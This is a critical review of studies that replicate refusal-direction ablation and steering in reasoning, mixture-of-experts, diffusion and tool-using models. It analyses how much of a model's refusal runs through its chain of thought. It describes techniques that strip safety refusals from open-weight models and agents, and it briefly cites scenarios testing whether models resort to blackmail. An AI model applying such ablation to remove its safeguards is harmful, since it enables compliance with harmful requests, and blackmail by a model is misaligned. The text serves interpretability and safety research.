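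The refusal rates on the 487 prompts are not comparable to the original results for chat models, although they look similar. Yamaguchi and colleagues count a prompt as refused when the mean score of its outputs is below 0.4. Suppose an ablated model refuses 10 times out of 25, scoring 0 each time, and scores 0.9 on the other 15 outputs. The mean is 0.54, so the prompt counts as answered even though the model refused 40% of the time. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B average 0.50 to 0.60 on the 24 prompts, with a very wide spread, which suggests that this happens often.

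The researchers conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. This is plausible, but they ran no chat model through the same procedure. The original experiment used different prompts, different judges and one response per prompt, and ablation worked poorly in some cases there too, notably on Llama-2 with its default system prompt. The 24 prompts are also a hard test, because all four models consistently refuse them. Running the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts with the same judge would be a much fairer comparison.

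The claim that ablation barely harms capabilities replicates least well. The researchers ablated the chain-of-thought direction and tested the models on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini (varied reasoning tasks). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. If ablation had no effect and the combinations were independent, 10 or more declines would occur about 2% of the time. Excluding TruthfulQA, the original chat models lost far less on average.

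Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in reasoning models. Two changes in method could also explain the result. The selection rule no longer includes a check for side effects on harmless prompts, and the new benchmarks require long chains of thought, in which small errors can build up. Repeating the original benchmarks with thinking off would help separate these explanations, at least in Qwen3-8B.

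The directions from the two positions generally have low cosine similarity, which the researchers interpret as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. The low similarity is weak evidence, because many different directions can control refusal in a single chat model, and an average over a whole chain of thought includes a lot that the template tokens lack, such as the style of the reasoning.

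### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A router sends each token through only a few of them, such as 4 out of 32 in GPT-OSS-20B. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. They subtracted the difference in means at one layer rather than ablating that direction, and counted full responses to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench.

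| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% → 94% | 0% → 66% | 0% → 83% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46% → 92% | 8% → 77% | 6% → 77% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 64% → 90% | 35% → 94% | 52% → 93% |

Removal clearly works in this class. This is not very surprising, because all the experts write to the same residual stream, so a direction in it can be effective whichever experts the router picks. OLMoE is the least informative of the three models because, even before any intervention, it answered at least half of the harmful instructions in two of the three settings.

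Marbut and colleagues kept the original first-token score for GPT-OSS-20B. They recognised that the score would not work if the model began with a chain of thought, so they used a prompt format that makes the model skip its reasoning and begin with the answer. This allows the selection rule to work, but it also changes the model class, because they in effect tested GPT-OSS-20B as a mixture-of-experts chat model. The result is therefore no evidence about how the model refuses when it reasons.

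It does show that the model can refuse without a chain of thought, and that this refusal depends heavily on one direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered refusal in GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on, but they computed their own direction and used different prompts and a different judge. Connecting the two studies would require taking the direction found with reasoning skipped and ablating it while the model reasons. Nobody has reported that experiment. If refusals then stopped, the same direction would control refusal in both modes.

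The format did not suppress reasoning completely, either. When Marbut and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B with directions from individual experts, outputs that neither refused nor complied often contained misplaced chain-of-thought reasoning about the request.

In those expert-level experiments, a direction from a single expert achieved on average 78% of the full-layer effect when the search could choose the layer and token position, but 54% when it was restricted to the location that worked best for the full layer. Fixing the location in advance made a real mechanism look weaker. The percentages somewhat overstate the experts' relative effect, because their search also tuned the steering strength and judged sample outputs, which the full-layer search did not.

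The study also tested whether refusal is better steered with directions from experts that are active much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. These directions worked better than directions from randomly chosen experts in GPT-OSS-20B, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. In those two models, the router's response to harmful prompts did not predict which experts could control refusal.

### Diffusion language models

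A masked diffusion language model starts with a response made of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right, and every position can attend to every other. The first token has no special role, so the original refusal score has no natural counterpart. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the score with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, which judged complete responses to 32 validation prompts. The paper otherwise followed the original method closely and tested on the same 100 requests.

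In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, ablation cut refusals from 97% to 0% and the share of responses that the classifier labeled safe from 99% to 16%. LLaDA-1.5 gave similar results. These results are close to the original figures for chat models and are good evidence that ablation also works in models that generate text very differently.

The third model, MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, was trained on chains of thought and behaved differently. It refused only 26% of harmful prompts before ablation and 16% after, a drop that could be due to chance in a sample of 100 prompts. The share of safe responses fell more clearly, from 50% to 31%. But directions from many different layers and tokens reduced safety in this model, so ablation may have disrupted the model generally. The MMaDA results don't justify Shnaidman and colleagues' description of the effect as robust across model families.

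Their most useful result is that directions from template tokens before the user's message worked about as well as directions from tokens after it. This would be impossible in an ordinary chat model, where those earlier tokens can't attend to the request. The original method was restricted to end-of-instruction tokens because attention was one-way, so researchers replicating the finding should search any fixed token that has access to the whole request.

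The researchers also applied the LLaDA direction to Llama-3 8B, where it had no effect, and concluded that safety representations depend on the architecture. The test doesn't support this conclusion, because unrelated models don't share coordinates even when their architectures match. Transfer between languages within LLaDA is more informative. A direction computed from English prompts cut refusals of Chinese translations from 97% to 1%, so it does not depend on English wording.

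### One direction or several in Qwen3

*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a forum post based on an internship project, challenges the claim that one dimension is enough. Its author sorted about 1,200 harmful prompts by topic, computed a difference-in-means direction for each topic, and ablated increasing numbers of these directions in Qwen3 models. Ablating several directions together removed refusal in the 8B and 14B models, but ablating only one did not.

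Yamaguchi and colleagues obtained a large effect in Qwen3-8B with one direction, although the model still sometimes refused the hardest prompts. The two results are consistent if one direction carries much of the refusal signal and others carry the rest. The results could also differ because of how each study searched for directions. The post took activations from the last prompt token, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over several tokens and chose the layer by its effect on complete outputs. If the post's search found a weak first direction, additional directions would seem necessary.

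The post gives a reason to suspect the search. It reports that ablating a single direction can have a success rate of 0% in Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, so neither size nor reasoning can explain the failure. Wollschläger and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B show that having several directions is not unique to reasoning models. Directions that differ by topic may still act as one control, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues for chat models.

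Ablating more directions also removes more of the activation, so the fair comparison is with ablating an equal number of directions unrelated to refusal. The post does not report this comparison. Its capability check found no significant loss except in the 14B model, but it used only 100 MMLU questions, so the standard error is 4 or 5 percentage points. The check could miss a loss as large as those in the four reasoning models.

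### Tool-using agents

An agent acts through tool calls, so it can do something unsafe without writing anything that reads as compliance. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that refusal steering developed for single-turn chat also nearly eliminates refusal in agents built on four open-weight model families, while leaving most of their abilities intact.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a weaker connection between the refusal direction and tool use. A low projection on the direction predicted unsafe calls in every model, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But ablating the direction raised the rate of tool calls in some models and lowered it in others, by only about 5 to 22 percentage points. After ablation, 64–78% of the models' calls were unsafe, compared with 61–89% before. The paper describes the direction as a strong predictor but only a partial mediator.

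The two findings needn't conflict. The models in *Behavior Beyond Text* already made mostly unsafe calls before ablation, so there was little refusal to remove. Testing whether ablation removes refusal requires a model that refuses in the setting being tested, and a model that refuses in chat may not refuse there.

The claim that refusal can be read from a direction in a model's activations seems to hold when the model has tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one refusal direction with tools available but no tool action requested, and another with a tool action requested. Each direction predicted refusals in the other condition almost as well as in its own, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 1.00 compared with 0.81 to 1.00.

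Steering results are harder to interpret in agents. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, so a strength that suits a chat model may be wrong for an agent. Even a clear effect may have little to do with refusal. In *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, a difference-in-means vector changed how well Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, resisted malicious instructions in tool descriptions. It often worked by making the attack less salient to the model rather than simply producing more refusals.

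### Claims without a test

| Study | Removal stops refusal | Addition causes refusal | One dimension is enough | Capabilities barely suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, July 2025 | Largely, in one model | On harmful prompts only | Enough for a large effect | No benchmark |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, later version | Largely, but less so on the hardest prompts | No test | Unclear | No |
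| Marbut and colleagues | Largely, with reasoning skipped in GPT-OSS-20B | No test | Enough for a large effect | No benchmark |
| Shnaidman and colleagues | Yes in two models, unclear in MMaDA | No test | Yes in two models | No benchmark in the main tests |
| *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* | Yes, with several directions | No result | Not at 8B or 14B, after a narrow search | Too few questions to tell |

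Evidence supports the ablation result in model families that the original experiment didn't cover, including models from OpenAI and Mistral. The addition tests are missing, and they matter most for reasoning models. A reasoning model might refuse only when the request looks harmful and the chain of thought also contains an objection, which ablation alone can't detect. To test for this, researchers would add the refusal direction on harmless prompts and check whether the model refuses in fluent text after an otherwise normal chain of thought.

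Replications also often omit controls. *Rogue scalpel*, a post by a co-author of a steering study, reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "Portugal" direction made it speak Portuguese and also refuse less. A drop in refusals after steering is therefore not enough to identify a refusal direction.

In a small reproduction on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, Leung (2026, *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*) found that ablating the difference in means lowered refusal, while ablating a random direction of the same length did not. This control is worth including, but it is an easy test for ablation to pass. A random direction among thousands of dimensions usually accounts for very little of the activation, and matching its length makes no difference because ablation uses only the orientation. A harder control would ablate the difference in means between two harmless topics,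 chosen so that this removes as much of the activation as ablating the refusal direction does. The later study by Yamaguchi and colleagues has neither control. Since their ablation also damaged general reasoning, some of the fall in refusals may come from that damage.

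## Experiments that fix, remove or regenerate the chain of thought

Intervening on a reasoning model's activations also changes its chain of thought, which is then in the model's context when it answers. If the model complies, the cause could be the edited activations, the changed chain of thought or both, and most ablation results so far can't show which.

### Two routes to the answer

An intervention can affect the answer directly, because the answer tokens are computed from edited activations whatever the chain of thought contains. It can also affect the answer by changing what the model writes while thinking, and an unedited model given that text might comply too. Chat models have a small version of this problem, since the first words of a reply influence the rest. If a direction worked only through the text, ablating it would still stop refusals, but refusal would not depend on the direction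 in the way the original finding describes.

Statisticians study such cases as mediation. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives the example of how a younger brother affects a first child's education. The brother may take up resources directly, but his birth may also lead the parents to have fewer children.

For refusal, let Y(s, c) be the compliance rate with steering off (s = 0) or on (s = 1) and with chain c in the context. Let c₀ be the chain the model writes without steering and c₁ the one it writes with steering. Then

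total effect = Y(1, c₁) − Y(0, c₀)

direct effect = Y(1, c₀) − Y(0, c₀)

mediated effect = total effect − direct effect = Y(1, c₁) − Y(1, c₀)

This is the natural direct effect, in which each prompt keeps the chain it would have had anyway. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses the same definition for AI agents. It changes one step, keeps every later step as it was in the original run, and counts the rest of the total effect as mediated. It also points out that the last equation is an identity, so checking that the parts add up does not test whether the estimates are correct. For a controlled direct effect, every prompt instead gets the same chain, such as an empty one.

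Steering at every token changes the activations at the thinking tokens even when the words stay the same, so the "direct" effect includes every effect of steering that doesn't come from a change in the words.

### Steering with the chain kept, removed or rewritten

Yang and colleagues separated the two routes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused without intervention. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless Alpaca prompts from the mean on refused harmful prompts, both taken at the last template token before the chain of thought. They then subtracted this direction at one layer and every token position, and measured how often the model complied under greedy decoding.

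| Chain of thought in the context | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | 0% | 39% |
| None | Not run | 70% |
| Written under steering | 48% | 94% |

They also tried a direction from the end-of-think token with the original chain and got 43%. With 100 prompts, this is not distinguishable from 39%.

The direct effect is 39 points, so the mediated effect is 94 − 39 = 55 points. Supplying the steered chain with steering off gives a second estimate of the text's influence, 48 points. The text therefore accounts for 48 to 55 of the 94 points, depending on whether steering is off or on when the chain changes.

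The two separate effects add up to 87 points, 7 short of the combined effect. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that gap would also be about 7 points, so the effects may simply be additive. But the model complied with at least seven prompts only when both changes were made, since steering alone and text alone could together account for at most 87. Per-prompt results would show the exact number.

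Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and the chain of thought jointly maintain refusal, and their data support this for the one model they tested. The 94% condition is the closest match to the original chat-model experiment, because the model generates everything after the prompt under the intervention. By that standard, removing the signal stops nearly all refusals in this model too, so the 39% result does not by itself show that the replication failed.

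Greedy decoding gives only one chain per prompt, so the 0% baseline means that the model refused each request once. Almost any disturbance would make it write a different chain, and some of those chains would end in compliance. In a July 2025 study, Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled responses to prompts that this model had refused once and found a mean compliance score of 0.14. A few of the 94 points could therefore come just from generating a new chain. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar strength would measure this effect, but the steering study has no such control.

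The study also reports compliance for each layer on the test prompts, and the headline figures appear to come from the best layer in each condition. Selecting the best layer this way biases the figures upwards, and the best layer may differ between conditions. This selection is unlikely to explain the largest differences, such as the 31-point gap between the original chain and no chain, which has a 95% interval of about 18 to 44 points.

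An "original" chain is not always a clear argument for refusing. Yang and colleagues print two cases in which steering worked with the original chain in place. In both, most of the chain is about how to carry out the request, although the unsteered model then refused. Another printed chain supports refusal throughout, and both compliant answers shown for that request come with a rewritten chain. Three examples are weak evidence, but the 39% may consist largely of prompts whose original chains gave only mixed support for refusal. Sorting the original chains by how strongly they support refusal would test this.

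Pasting text into a context can also misstate the text's influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of adding a sentence to a chain of thought, in scenarios that test whether a model resorts to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by people or taken from another context changed the outcome very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets ended the behaviour completely. An unsteered model would probably not write the steered chains, so the 48% may understate the text's influence. The risk is smaller in Yang and colleagues' experiment because they let the model generate only the answer, whereas the models in *Thought Branches* kept reasoning after the insertion and could correct it.

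Another experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests a way to find which part of a chain matters. They gave a distilled Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and kept the chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from each question, pasted in longer and longer portions of the chain, and sampled 100 continuations from each portion. Over 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the portions grew, rather than jumping at a single sentence. Repeating this with steered chains would show whether the 48% comes from an opening sentence, a final plan or many small shifts in between.

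### The missing run

Compliance under steering was 39% with the original chain of thought and 70% with no chain, and Yang and colleagues infer that the chain actively reinforces refusal. They did not test the unsteered model without a chain, so the 70% could be partly due to removing the chain. If the unsteered model complied 50% of the time without a chain, steering would be responsible for only 20 of the 70 points.

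In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same distilled model under conditions close to the missing one. They gave it 310 requests from the StrongREJECT dataset, with an empty thinking block inserted and greedy decoding. A safety classifier judged 99.7% of the responses safe. The prompts differ, and a safe response is not always a refusal, but the figure without steering is probably close to zero, so steering seems to account for almost all of the 70%.

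The same study casts doubt on whether the claim about reinforcement holds generally. With normal thinking, only 46.6% of the model's responses were safe. This comparison exaggerates the harm done by thinking, because Jiang and colleagues judged the chain and the answer together, and an empty chain contains nothing harmful. When they judged answers separately, pooling DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled versions, about 64% were safe on these requests, still well below the 95% to 99.7% that the distilled models reached with empty chains. Yin and colleagues similarly found that cutting the chain short in distilled models and forcing an answer raised the refusal rate.

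So thinking usually makes this model more likely to comply. The steering study used prompts that the model had refused after thinking, so the original chains all ended in refusal. The drop from 70% to 39% shows that such a chain makes the model more likely to keep refusing when steered. This result doesn't cover chains that lead to compliance, which are common in this model.

Evidence from a different behaviour also suggests that thinking can amplify steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards or away from calling an external tool, with thinking on and off. The figures show the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each direction.

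| Benchmark and direction | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool call | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards a tool call | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from a tool call | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, towards a tool call | 53% | 27% |

This resembles the difference between 94% and 70% for refusal. But in both studies, the model also generates many more tokens under steering when it thinks. Supplying the steered chain to an unsteered Qwen3-4B would show how much of the difference comes from the text of the chain. Steering along a control direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the steering effect is not general disruption.

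### Five chains per prompt, five answers per chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the influence of the chain of thought without editing any activations. They used the same StrongREJECT-scored samples as for their refusal directions, with five chains per prompt and five answers for each chain. They added 500 borderline prompts, bringing the total to 2,446, because some models refused so much of the main set.

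This works like a small randomised experiment. The prompt stays the same and chance determines which chain the model writes. If answers differ systematically between chains, the text of the chains must be responsible. The researchers compared two quantities for each prompt:

- the spread given the prompt, which is the standard deviation of all 25 scores;
- the spread given the chain, which is the standard deviation of the five scores after one chain, averaged over the five chains.

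Three prompts illustrate what the comparison can show. Prompt B uses the mean scores the researchers report for a real prompt in the distilled Llama model, where repeated answers from the same chain of thought never differed. Prompts A and C are invented.

| Prompt | Mean score after each chain | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always refused | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
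| B: the chain decides | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| C: still open after the chain | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.16 |

For B, 40% of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0, so the spread given the prompt is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. Fixing the chain reduces this to zero. For C, each chain leads to two compliant answers and three refusals, so the spread stays at 0.49 when the chain is fixed. The average spread falls by half, although no single prompt's spread does.

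The spread fell in all four models.

| Model | Mean score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the chain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues correctly conclude that the chain of thought causally influences refusal, but these averages support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because a standard deviation from five scores tends to be smaller than one from 25. Suppose a model complies 10% of the time on every prompt, regardless of its chain. The expected standard deviation is about 0.28 with 25 scores and 0.17 with five, a 38% reduction that is as large as the one in Qwen3-8B. With a compliance rate of 50%, the same bias would produce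 a reduction of only 12%. A simple correction would be to shuffle each prompt's 25 scores among its chains many times and check how far the real reduction exceeds the shuffled ones.

Individual prompts provide much stronger evidence. The distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B each have at least 32 prompts like B, with a spread of at least 0.43 given the prompt and at most 0.03 given the chain. If the chain had no influence and each answer were a coin toss, all five answers after one chain would agree with probability 1/16, and this would happen for all five chains with probability (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million. Chance can't produce 32 such cases in 2,446 prompts, so the text of the chain must determine whether the model refuses these prompts.

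The test does not show which words matter, or whether the chain amounts to weighing reasons in any useful sense. It also can't detect the chain's effect when every chain leads to the same decision. If every chain for a prompt identified the same danger and led to a refusal, both spreads would be zero, even if the model would have complied without a chain.

### Why early prediction does not rule this out

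Ri and colleagues found that a probe at the first thinking token predicts quite accurately whether the model will refuse. This is compatible with the chain of thought sometimes deciding the outcome, because the outcome may be settled by then for most prompts but still open for a minority.

For example, suppose a model always refuses 40 of 100 prompts and always answers another 40. On the remaining 20, the outcome depends on the chain, which is equally likely to lead to a refusal or an answer. A probe that perfectly identifies the three groups, but has no information about the coming chain, classifies the first 80 prompts correctly and half of the remaining 20. Its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.98. That AUROC is higher than any pooled AUROC in the study, even though the chain determines the outcome for a fifth of the prompts.

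The sampling results fit this explanation. The spread of scores for one prompt can't exceed 0.5, so GPT-OSS-20B's average of 0.045 could come from 9% of prompts if their scores were evenly split and the rest never varied. The figure is 21% for Qwen3-8B, but 42% and 46% for the two distilled DeepSeek models. These percentages would be higher if the splits were less even. The main probe results cover Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but neither distilled DeepSeek model, so they come from models in which less of the outcome depends on the chain.

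Ri and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion, that the chain of thought is largely a rationalisation after the fact. They sampled eight chains per prompt, cut each after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. With q as the share of refusals after a given cut, they calculated

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

and averaged it over chains. A fair coin would give 0.875 with eight responses. The models were already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the chain.

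This shows that the later 80% of the chain rarely changes the outcome, but it can't show that the first 20% is irrelevant. If one opening always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the variance across continuations would be zero for both, even though the opening determined the outcome. Testing whether the opening matters requires comparing refusal rates between different openings to the same prompt, as the five-chain test does.

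Ri and colleagues' own data contain further evidence that the text of the chain matters. One safety method they tested inserts a five-word safety reminder at the start of the chain. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it lowered compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The effect in Qwen3-8B was smaller: harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 68.2%. They reasonably object that the reminder makes models refuse more without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the result also shows that a few words in the chain can change an otherwise predictable outcome.

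Turning thinking on or off changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set, with 32 samples in each mode. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. The majority outcome doesn't capture shifts that stay on one side of 50%, so a prompt whose refusal rate falls from 95% to 55% counts as unchanged.

The researchers also looked for places where the chain switches between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. They generated 100 answers from before each switch and 100 from after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect, often because the outcome was already almost certain, so text that sounds like deliberation is a poor sign that a decision is still open. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

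### Two studies of the same model

The steering study's 94% is hard to reconcile with the ablation results from Yamaguchi and colleagues. Their mean compliance score was only 0.294 in the same distilled Llama model, also with a newly generated chain of thought and a direction from the end-of-prompt tokens. In their July study it was 0.06. A reader who compared these figures directly could conclude that the finding both replicates and fails to replicate in the same model.

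| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Ablation at every layer and token | Subtraction at one layer and every token |
| Contrast sets | Harmful and borderline prompts, consistently refused or consistently answered | Refused harmful prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts |
| Tokens behind the direction | Average over the template tokens after the request | The last of those tokens |
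| Test prompts | 24 that all four models in the study refuse | 100 that this model refused once |
| Decoding | Up to 25 sampled outputs per prompt | One greedy output per prompt |
| Judge and unit | StrongREJECT, mean score | Llama Guard, share of compliant responses |
| Result | 0.294 | 94% |

The difference in units explains little of the gap. If a compliant answer typically scores 0.9, a mean of 0.294 corresponds to compliance in about a third of outputs. The judges could add to the gap, because StrongREJECT gives less credit to vague answers. One response that Yang and colleagues print as an example of compliance describes its options only in general terms and ends by recommending an ethical alternative.

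The choice of test prompts probably explains much more. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the same end-of-prompt direction on a wider set of 487 prompts, the number that the model refused fell from about 188 to 49. At least 74% of the prompts it had refused therefore no longer counted as refused. Their threshold for counting a refusal as removed was lenient, but 74% is much closer to 94% than the result on the 24 hardest prompts is.

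At baseline, the other study's model refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests, whereas Yin and colleagues found that two distilled models responded harmfully to roughly a third of JailbreakBench prompts. Differences in prompt format, decoding or judge may explain the gap, and they could also affect how easily steering works.

The decoding method may widen the gap further. Suppose steering makes the model comply 70% of the time on every prompt. Sampling would give a compliance rate near 70%, but greedy decoding could give a much higher rate if the most probable path usually ends in compliance. Greedy decoding could also miss a weak effect that never changes the most probable path.

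However, a direction from the chain of thought scored 0.888 in the same model with the same hard prompts, sampling and strict judge, so those conditions can't be the whole explanation. The end-of-prompt direction must be weaker in some way, or less suited to ablation.

The choice of contrast sets could weaken the effect of subtracting the direction on the chain of thought. The direction from Yang and colleagues, like the original one, can represent harm as well as refusal, so subtracting it may lead the model to treat a harmful request as an ordinary task and write its chain of thought accordingly. Subtracting a direction computed from refused and answered harmful prompts removes less of the harm signal.

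The choice of operation could matter just as much. Suppose refused prompts average −2 along the direction and answered prompts average −6. Subtracting the difference of 4 moves the refused prompts' average to −6, the average for answered prompts. Ablation sets every prompt to 0, which is further towards refusal than −2. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* raised the general problem that zero need not be a meaningful value for a concept. Measuring each group's average component along the direction would show whether that problem applies here.

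The most plausible explanation is that the 24 prompts are unusually hard and that the two end-of-prompt directions, or the operations applied to them, differ in strength. The published results can't separate these causes. Testing each direction with both ablation and subtraction on both sets of test prompts, using the same sampling and judge, would take only eight runs and would show whether the result depends mainly on the direction, the operation or the prompts.

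## Distilled and reinforcement-learning-trained models compared

Those two studies disagree about a distilled Llama model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, as did several other models in the refusal experiments. A model trained to imitate another model's chains of thought may refuse differently from one that developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. There are therefore at least two kinds of reasoning model on which to test a replication, and a finding could hold for one and fail for the other.

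### How developers trained the models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the teacher's training. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on thousands of example conversations, then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It fine-tuned the model again on a mix of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. Only this last stage rewarded safety. For that reward, DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored the chain of thought as well as the answer.

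The students had much simpler training. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training. DeepSeek appears to have used the same samples for R1's own second round of fine-tuning, which came before the safety reward. If so, the students imitated a version of R1 that had not yet had its safety training.

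| Model | Reasoning training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and -Qwen-7B | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 | None documented |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from Qwen3-235B-A22B, without reinforcement learning | No separate stage described |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes | Not described in the refusal studies |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning | Training to reason over written safety policies |

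Qwen3-8B was distilled in two stages. It first trained on its teacher's outputs, then generated its own responses while training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. It therefore learned partly from its own text, as an RL-trained model does, but without rewards.

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to recall safety policies and reason about them in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account.

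Sources disagree on how Phi-4-Reasoning was trained. Yin and colleagues list it among the models trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Hariri and colleagues say it was trained on curated examples and that a separate model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was trained with reinforcement learning. Phi-4-Reasoning had little or no refusal cliff, and the wrong label could lead readers to attribute that to reinforcement learning.

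### The decision, sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the chain of thought where the outcome forms. They used prompts for which the chain had decided the outcome in their five-chain test. They cut off every chain after each sentence in turn, and the model wrote the rest of the chain and an answer ten times from each cut. The researchers then measured the spread of the ten scores, which is near zero once the outcome is settled.

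The results cover 32 prompts in each of two models. In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after just one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually.

Some of this contrast may come from plotting each cut's position as a fraction of the chain, because the two models probably write chains of very different lengths. The two unmodified GPT-OSS-20B chains that the researchers print contain four and seven short sentences, while the distilled model's printed chain runs to several paragraphs. If both models settled after two sentences, that would be 5% of the way through a 40-sentence chain but 40% of the way through a five-sentence one. The printed GPT-OSS-20B chains are for clearly harmful requests, though, and chains for borderline requests may be longer. Plotting the spread against the number of sentences instead would show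 how much of the contrast remains.

The prompts also differ between the models. The three published examples for the distilled model are requests for help with fraud or disinformation. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are more ambiguous, and one is a request for a persuasive post on a contested political question. Any model might take longer to settle on refusing or complying when a request is ambiguous. A fairer test would use prompts that both models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply with.

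### The same opening sentences in a second student

To isolate the effect of the first sentence, Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the distilled Llama model's opening sentence and let it write the rest 15 times. For one request about a financial crime, the mean compliance score was 0.00 when the opening contained "someone is asking me" and 0.98 when it contained "I'm trying to figure out". With the same sentences, the scores were 0.13 and 1.00 for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B, which has a different base model but the same teacher.

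Yamaguchi and colleagues published scores for 28 opening sentences from chains for six requests. Across all 28, the two models' scores correlate at about 0.95, but the Qwen model was more compliant on average (0.51, compared with 0.41). There is a clear pattern in the wording, although the researchers stress how similar the sentences are in meaning.

| Wording of the opening sentence | Sentences | Mean score, distilled Llama | Mean score, distilled Qwen |
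|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone is asking" or "the user is asking" | 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mentions a user, a person to help or a query, without "is asking" | 5 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Starts on the task directly | 14 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

This grouping was made after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new sentences. It does suggest that the important difference is whether the chain of thought presents the request as someone else's question or as the model's own task.

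The researchers suggest that both students may have inherited these associations from R1. A simpler explanation is that a text that opens with an attempt to work something out usually goes on to work it out, while a text that opens with a stranger's troubling question is more likely to discuss the stranger's motives. Any model that predicts text well might therefore continue the two openings differently, regardless of its teacher.

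The experiment has no control for the shared teacher. Qwen3-8B, which has a different teacher, could serve as one if given the same 28 sentences. A similarly high correlation in Qwen3-8B would mean that the shared teacher explains little of the original result. R1's samples might still determine how often a student starts with each kind of opening, but that is a separate question. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested transfer in only one direction and did not test R1 itself.

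### Is distillation the cause?

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation could contribute to the contrast between the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, because a student model may learn to imitate deliberation without its full function. They caution that they can't attribute the contrast to training alone, because the models also differ in size, at 8 and 20 billion parameters.

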